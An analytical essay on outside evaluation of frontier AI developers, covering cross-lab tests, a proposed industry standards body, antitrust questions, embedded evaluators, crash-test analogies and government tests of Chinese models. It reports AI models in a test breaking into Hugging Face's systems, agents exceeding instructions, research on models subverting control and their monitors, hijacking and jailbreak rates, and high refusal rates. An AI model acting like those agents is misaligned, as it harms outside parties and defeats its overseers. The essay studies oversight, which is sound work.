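The nearest thing to an INPO visit in frontier AI took place in early summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drug synthesis and bioweapons. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced errors but made them less useful. They were good at protecting their system prompts but did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to bypass their safety training.

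Both companies therefore published unflattering results about a rival and accepted some about themselves. A rival's staff also bring skills that few nonprofits can match. But the companies gave each other shallower access than METR or SecureBio later received. The models were already on sale, so the findings could not delay a launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out. Neither company looked at how the other monitored its agents or made decisions. Anthropic also warned that it had developed its tests on its own models, which could make comparisons unfair.

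When rivals evaluate each other's models, each would benefit from the other's embarrassment, but each also knows that the other is about to publish its own evaluation, so both might soften their criticism. Commercial conflict can also interrupt the arrangement. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said that access for safety testing would continue.

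In September 2026, Elon Musk called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies to test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The findings could then affect a launch, but every participant would also see what its competitors were about to sell.

### A FINRA for AI

FINRA is a private body funded by the firms it regulates, but its power comes from the state. Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join, so they can't escape strict rules by staying outside the club. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them, and an expelled firm generally has to leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

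The idea of an equivalent for AI gained support quickly in 2026. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised version in April. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal oversight, and Google's used FINRA's structure. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a body that would test the most powerful models before their release. According to Claims Journal (2026), the federal government would oversee the body and industry would fund it. Independent technical experts would review the models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised the proposal.

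According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three developers were already discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis.

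By then the plan was losing government involvement. The fullest public summary is 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relies on The Information's unnamed sources. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

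On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, or how to divide that work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, although 李 notes that some people on the list had not yet been approached.

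SAFA was still a plan in early December 2026, and the three companies had not announced a launch, members or penalties. In October several developers signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers may therefore choose their auditors before SAFA exists to certify them.

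The SAFA plan keeps FINRA's industry funding but drops the parts that make FINRA effective. A developer that disliked a SAFA finding could apparently resign and keep selling its models. SAFA more closely resembles Responsible Care after it began to require outside certification, which is still an improvement on the Frontier Model Forum. Common rules for incident reports would make developers easier to compare, and a certified auditor would be harder to dismiss as amateurish. SAFA could also gain enforcement power later if a government or a large customer required its certificate.

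### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law allows competitors to write standards together, as long as their agreements don't unreasonably restrain trade. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, points out that private bodies already write standards for products from building materials to electronics. Robert Pitofsky, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), opposed schemes designed to shut out innovative rivals or to disguise a plain agreement not to compete. But he argued in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that exaggerated readings of the law should not block well-meant self-regulation.

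The Supreme Court ruled on an abuse of this kind in 1988. Makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of the association that writes the national electrical code and voted to keep plastic conduit out of the code, which descends from the fire insurers' rules of the 1890s. The court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. In AI, a comparable abuse might be companies that sell closed models writing a safety test that open-weight models could never pass.

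Much of the 2026 argument is about letting AI companies slow development together, which is more drastic than testing. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to do this, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. An agreement to slow down limits what competitors produce, so courts have good reason to suspect it. A shared rule that an evaluator must have 20 business days with each model limits output much less, and its purpose is easier to defend.

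Lawyers disagree about how much protection such rules need. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, want a law to stop uncertainty from deterring legitimate security work. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, propose that states authorise cooperation instead. A long-standing doctrine lets competitors cooperate in ways that federal law would otherwise forbid, as long as a state clearly authorises and actively supervises the cooperation.

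Miller is probably right about writing standards, sharing test methods and hiring evaluators, but enforcement is harder. The club's strongest sanction against a developer that refused evaluation would be for Google, Microsoft and Amazon to stop renting it computers, and competitors that jointly cut off a rival would invite a lawsuit. FINRA can expel a broker because Congress gave it that role and a federal regulator supervises it. Government oversight would therefore give SAFA the legal protection and enforcement power it otherwise lacks.

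### Developers outside the club

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men run companies that compete with the founders, so their objections are as self-interested as the founders' enthusiasm, but the cost of evaluations alone could justify those objections. A programme that costs $20 million a year might ruin a start-up with $50 million in revenue, though OpenAI could easily afford it.

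SAFA's planners seem to want to require evaluation only for models above a certain capability threshold. The first round would leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though later rounds could include them. The threshold would spare small companies the expense, but it would also leave the founders evaluating mainly themselves, and they already use outside evaluators the most. A club could make the most difference to developers that have no evaluator, but a voluntary club has little to offer them beyond its name.

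Foreign developers are harder for an industry club to reach. Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* that the Chinese company Moonshot surprised the industry with its Kimi K3 model in the same week that support was building for Hassabis's plan. If American developers accepted a month of testing before each release and Moonshot did not, they would lose a month to a competitor that the club could neither inspect nor expel. Musk at least proposes inviting the Chinese companies to take part, though rivals and evaluators can test those companies' open-weight models without their permission.

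## How rivals copied one another after the 2026 incidents

A developer can copy a rival's practice without joining an industry group or waiting for a standard. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic. By late November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside teams work in their offices, which their chief executives had promised on the same day. But the two companies granted quite different access, so a developer that copies a practice may not copy all of it.

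### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack lasted several days. OpenAI had restricted the models' internet access, and nobody had asked them to attack another company.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR and the third was a contractor for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was published on 26 August. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators also had far more material than three people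 could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Other cases kept the subject in the news. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) notes that a new case of agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. On 15 September, a US House committee held a briefing on such incidents with Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face.

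Apollo Research cited the break-in to support its case for embedded evaluators, since a test of the final model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but it is hard to dispute that the problem arose that early.

### Two pledges on one day

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that he had long wanted developers to compete on safety, in a "race to the top", but had become convinced that this was not enough. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried about what a more capable group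 of agents with the same faults could do.

Amodei began his case for embedded evaluators with a weakness in Anthropic's own reports. They ran to hundreds of pages, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host evaluators, so it would not wait for its rivals to negotiate a shared promise, which might have taken months.

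Sam Altman responded the same day by promising that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues record general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but no comparable commitment from either.

Altman had good reason to answer quickly, and his promise required almost nothing of him on the day he made it. OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, and its closest rival had just offered to let outsiders check its safety practices. If OpenAI had said nothing, the public could have thought worse of it, as buyers do of a firm that hides the quality of its products.

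### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI; Microsoft did not sign.

Under the accord, a developer should have four layers of control:

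1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

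The third layer is a looser promise than Altman's. An auditor could meet it by visiting occasionally and reading what the company provides, without anything like an employee's access. The accord created no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. He also said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord nevertheless committed Google, Meta and xAI to some form of outside evaluation, which neither executive's pledge could do. It also gave OpenAI a promise that was easier to keep than Altman's pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented its programme in November as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge.

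### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic began carrying out its promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, cited both Amodei's pledge and the accord, and announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

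This is close to the standard that Charnock and colleagues propose. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, plus anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. They would also stay continuously, because a developer's models and controls keep changing. Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement, whereas the March trial had a fixed length.

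METR's other work from the same autumn illustrates how much the terms had changed. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a document Anthropic had written in August. They had agreed to do so before the new arrangement, worked from the report alone, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about two weeks later and drew on extensive internal evidence, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

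Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but the law prevents banks from sending their examiners away, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

Anthropic had also promised to use evaluators from several organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give them all access comparable to that of internal risk teams. By mid-October it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it had begun talking to Hugging Face.

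### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI took nine weeks to name its assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each had a different task.

Apollo's six-person team is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The investigation covers whether training rewards such behaviour and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

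Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI provides a handful of models, including at least one it uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends.

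Goodfire's assignment is further from an independent evaluation. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Its help could still make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps sooner than a public report would.

The table compares the three arrangements for which the most detail is public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
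|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | Unknown |
| Duration | Ongoing, as promised | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must hear about other approaches first | Unknown |
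| Internal messages | Unknown | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |

The restrictions on contact drew the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. An ordinary employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and read none of their messages would find it hard to do the job.

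Suppose OpenAI's documents describe a monitor that watches every agent, but engineers switched it off for two weeks because it kept raising false alarms. The engineers might mention this on Slack but never in a formal report. An assessor who had only the documents would have no reason to ask whether the monitor had been switched off, but one who could read the messages might come across it by accident.

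Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo had also said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and in early December it complained that even the agreed work had shrunk. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. That narrow scope could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models would act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they did.

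OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply is partly fair. Nobody had settled how an embedded assessment should work, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, had warned in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. A company that lets outsiders near its source code and training data also has reason to start cautiously, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in September and had not provided it by early December. It did not need an industry standard to know what that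 phrase meant, because it could have compared the assessors' access with that of its own employees.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Much less is documented about the other large American developers. Google, Meta and xAI agreed in the accord to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but it does not require them to let anyone work on site. Musk supported embedded evaluators in September but did not commit xAI to a programme. It is unclear whether any of the three has since let a team into its offices. They may still be choosing an auditor, because the White House later set a deadline of 31 December.

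Google and Meta at least had some experience to build on, since both had given METR access to internal models earlier in the year. At Microsoft, Nadella had voiced support for embedded evaluation, but the company had not signed the accord and had avoided making any promise that outsiders could hold it to.

### Copying the name of a practice

Sociologists have long had an explanation for why organisations in the same field grow alike. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt a practice because others expect it of any respectable organisation, whether or not it improves their work. Adopting it helps customers, officials and the public see the organisation as legitimate. If the practice gets in the way of the work, the organisation may keep it in name only and carry on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

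*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) added that organisations are most likely to copy each other when they are unsure what works. A company can't easily be blamed for doing what a successful rival does. AI developers were unsure in September 2026, since nobody knew which precaution would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) is the best-known test of how copying changes a practice. It studied how more than 2,700 American hospitals used total quality management, in which staff collect data on errors and delays and work in teams to remove the causes. The method came from manufacturing, so a hospital had to decide which parts to use. The study compared each hospital's choices with the usual mix among earlier adopters.

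Hospitals that adopted the programme early tended to fit it to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the version that had become standard, which helped their legitimacy but did less for their efficiency. Contact with other hospitals at first helped a hospital work out which parts of the programme suited it, but later encouraged it to do what everyone else did. Early and late adopters may have differed in ways the study could not measure, so the date of adoption may not explain the whole difference.

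### How well the hospital pattern fits

Anthropic resembles an early adopter because its March trial dealt with a specific problem it had with the software that monitors its agents, and no rival had tried anything similar.

OpenAI fits this pattern less well. Altman's pledge looks like a bid for legitimacy, but the programme that followed did not copy Anthropic's. OpenAI kept the word "embedded" but designed four separate projects around particular questions about its models, whereas a late-adopting hospital would have taken the standard package. Such tailoring can make an assessment more useful, but it can also let a developer decide in advance which questions outsiders may ask.

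Decoupling describes the gap between the pledge and the pilots better, though only partly. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that decouple to avoid inspection, because an inspector would notice that the practice existed only on paper. Embedded assessment is a form of inspection, so a developer can't fully adopt it and also avoid being inspected. It can only limit what inspectors see, for example by restricting them to one training run or a list of approved employees. OpenAI did this, but its programme wasn't empty, because it gave outsiders access to unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems that few had seen before.

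OpenAI's board could help close the gap. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found that large American companies that announced share buybacks were more likely not to carry them out when the chief executive had a lot of power over the board. OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce take access disputes to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also see Transluce's full findings. If the committee is willing to overrule management, assessors will have a way to widen a scope that is too narrow.

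Two developers are also a small sample compared with 2,700 hospitals, and OpenAI followed Anthropic too soon to count as a late adopter. Google, Meta and xAI would be a better test. If they behave like the late-adopting hospitals, they will hire the kind of auditor the accord describes, whether or not that kind suits the dangers of their own models.

### Other reasons for the same behaviour

Companies can act alike without copying each other, just as people all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, to use Max Weber's example. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported models that went beyond their test environments, so each had its own reason to want help.

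Still, the timing suggests some copying. METR's investigation came out on 26 August, but Altman didn't promise employee-like access until more than two weeks later, on the same day as Amodei. The incidents probably explain why both men were interested in evaluators, while Amodei's essay explains the date of Altman's promise. Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI too, because METR had already worked inside OpenAI for six days when Amodei wrote his essay.

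Public alarm would explain why two companies made promises in September that neither had made in March. It does less to explain how they kept those promises. The public had most reason to be alarmed about OpenAI, yet OpenAI granted evaluators the narrower access. Perhaps companies facing public alarm benefit mainly from announcing evaluations, since few people will check details such as whether an evaluator can read Slack.

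Fear of regulation is also a plausible motive. Congress was asking questions, and a company that already had evaluators in its offices could argue that it did not need a law requiring them. Trump's opposition to new rules made federal legislation less of a threat, although states were acting on their own. Amodei's later conduct fits this explanation badly. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among them. A company that hosted evaluators only to avoid a law would be unlikely to ask Congress to make them compulsory, although it might do so to place the same burden on its competitors.

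Critics have paid more attention to Anthropic's planned stock market listing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes pressure on Anthropic to reassure investors that safety problems would not disrupt the listing, which could value the company at more than $2 trillion. In the week it announced METR's access, Anthropic also devoted much of its investor presentation to safety.

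The listing may well have affected when Anthropic made its announcement and how prominently, but it explains the depth of the access less well. If Anthropic had wanted only to reassure investors, it could have hired an evaluator with a narrow assignment that was unlikely to turn up anything embarrassing. The offer is more credible because Anthropic instead gave six outsiders broad access to its internal tools shortly before the sale, when a bad finding could have been very expensive.

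The remaining explanation is that both companies came to believe they needed outside help. Anthropic's March trial supports this, because it took place before the alarm and the pledges. At OpenAI, the best evidence is Goodfire's assignment, which is useful mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and does little for its reputation. Mowshowitz also credits OpenAI with choosing good partners when nobody was forcing it to act. But this belief alone would not explain why OpenAI promised so much more than it delivered.

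Copying and conviction probably both played a part, and the two motives lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI mainly wanted to match Anthropic's announcement, it has little reason to grant more access once public attention moves on. If it wants to know what its own staff have missed, it is likely to let assessors speak to more employees and examine more than one training run. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approves and declines, so outsiders will have some evidence of OpenAI's motives.

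## Testing a developer that has not agreed to it

OpenAI decides what Transluce may see inside the company, but it sells access to its released models to almost anyone, so an evaluator can test them as a customer. An evaluator can also download a model whose weights are public, or grade a company on its published documents. The developer cannot refuse these evaluations, withdraw when the results look bad, or cut passages from the report. Developers that don't respond are still evaluated, so readers don't have to interpret their silence.

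An evaluator has the most freedom when a model's weights are open. It can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, retrain it and inspect its internal states, which is deeper access than closed developers usually grant. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 by running it on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a mistake in the setup (CAISI, 2026). An evaluator that buys access to a closed model can do much less, because the developer runs the model, usually with its safeguards on, and can close the account.

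### Crash tests that car makers opposed

Car makers have faced this kind of testing for decades. In February 1997 the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which several European governments supported, published its first crash results, for seven superminis. It gave each model up to four stars for occupant protection, based on a frontal and a side crash test. According to *Euro NCAP*, a guide from the AA, a British motoring organisation, the Ford Fiesta did best with three stars. The Rover 100 got one, and Rover stopped selling it a few months later, though the car was a 1980 design already near the end of its life.

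Manufacturers claimed that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass Euro NCAP's crash tests, according to the AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), and that no car could ever earn four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so in that round (Euro NCAP, 1997). This disproved the claim that four stars were impossible, but it didn't show that the ratings had changed the car's design, because Volvo could hardly have redesigned a car in five months.

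Renault is a better example of a company that responded. Its Laguna had earned three stars, and Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that the disappointed company then made safety a priority. In June 2001 the next Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, by then Euro NCAP's maximum. The European Commission notes that several manufacturers that had been very hostile now used their stars in advertising.

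The Commission cites research finding that cars rated three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or none. But from October 1998, European law also required new cars to pass front and side crash tests. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, David Ward of Global NCAP, an international crash-testing body, credits the law with halving deaths among car occupants. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the ratings and the law.

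Euro NCAP also rated the same cars on how badly they would injure a pedestrian, and manufacturers did very little in response. No car in the early tests scored more than two stars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Years later the Commission still called the industry's response "very poor". Only one car had by then earned four stars for pedestrian protection, and the Commission expected improvement only once a new law took effect. Pedestrians, like most potential victims of an AI catastrophe, are not the customers, so the pedestrian rating may be a better guide to how AI developers will respond than the better-known rating for people inside the car.

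### A new test and a quick redesign

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, provides clearer evidence. By 2012 nearly all cars did well in its older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. People were still dying in crashes that hit only a front corner, so IIHS added a "small overlap" test that drives 25% of the car's width into a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Only about 10% of the first vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor.

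By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Some makers reinforced existing models instead of waiting for a full redesign. IIHS was the only organisation running the small overlap test, so a law or another rating programme probably did not cause the change.

The redesigns seem to have saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) describes a study of frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics, the study found that drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger, because the crash records did not show which crashes were small overlap,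 so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash.

But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. When it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one would have earned a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor, with its structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker, so the difference was not simply cheating. IIHS added a passenger-side test the following year, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested did well on both sides.

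Crash tests work well without the manufacturer's consent because anyone can buy the same car the public drives, and can crash another one if the manufacturer disputes the result. Shoppers can also understand a star rating at a glance, and manufacturers know their next model will face the same test, so they can design for it.

### Governments test Chinese models

The US government has come closest to doing the same for AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running frontier American models. In the simulation, the hijacked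 DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get around safety training, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These differences are large, but the tester was not neutral. The White House had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The Chinese developers could object that their rivals' government ran the tests. The best defence against that objection is a method that others can repeat, and open weights let them do so.

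CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that an outside evaluation can add information even when a developer publishes its own results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on the answers to those.

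In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 after it went on sale but before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the weights were due to be published. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few tests, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

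### The AI Safety Index

An evaluator can grade a company's documents without access to its models. The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies this way since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, including whether independent experts get meaningful access before release. The reviewers gave grades in six areas, and the Institute averaged the grades.

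| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The last column is AI's closest equivalent to Maricopa County's public list of restaurants that refused a grade, although declining a survey is less serious than declining an evaluation. The Index also gives developers a small reason to let evaluators in, since OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment partly because of its external testing.

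A letter grade is as easy to read as a star rating, but it depends much more on judgement. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. A company can therefore raise its grade by writing a better policy, whether or not its staff follow it. Mistral, a French developer that publishes its models' weights, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalises open models, because the businesses using them add their own safety controls. The Institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, so companies with poor grades can more easily dismiss it as an opponent.

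### Whether a low score changed anything

The strongest evidence that an uninvited test can change an AI product comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Amazon's software, which the first test had left out, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women.

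Amazon later improved too, after its own bad result. But *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft did well at guessing gender and still had large disparities between groups on other tasks. As with the RAV4's passenger seat, companies fixed what the public test had measured. Publicity probably matters as well. According to *AI auditing* (2024), academic audits tend to bring the most visible change when they publicly name a company and journalists, campaigners or regulators take up the findings.

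There is little evidence for frontier models. DeepSeek has not publicly credited CAISI with any change. CAISI's published results for V4 Pro cover capability and cost, so they can't show whether DeepSeek fixed the hijacking problem. IIHS got its results by repeating one test on every new car, and CAISI would learn more about DeepSeek's response if it repeated one test on every new DeepSeek model.

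Moonshot is a more promising case. In October 2026, three months after the British and American test of Kimi K3, it announced that it had removed data related to hacking from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions. The timing is consistent with the test having influenced Moonshot, but Moonshot did not mention the test as a reason. China had also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the announcement. Moonshot must have filtered the data before then, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

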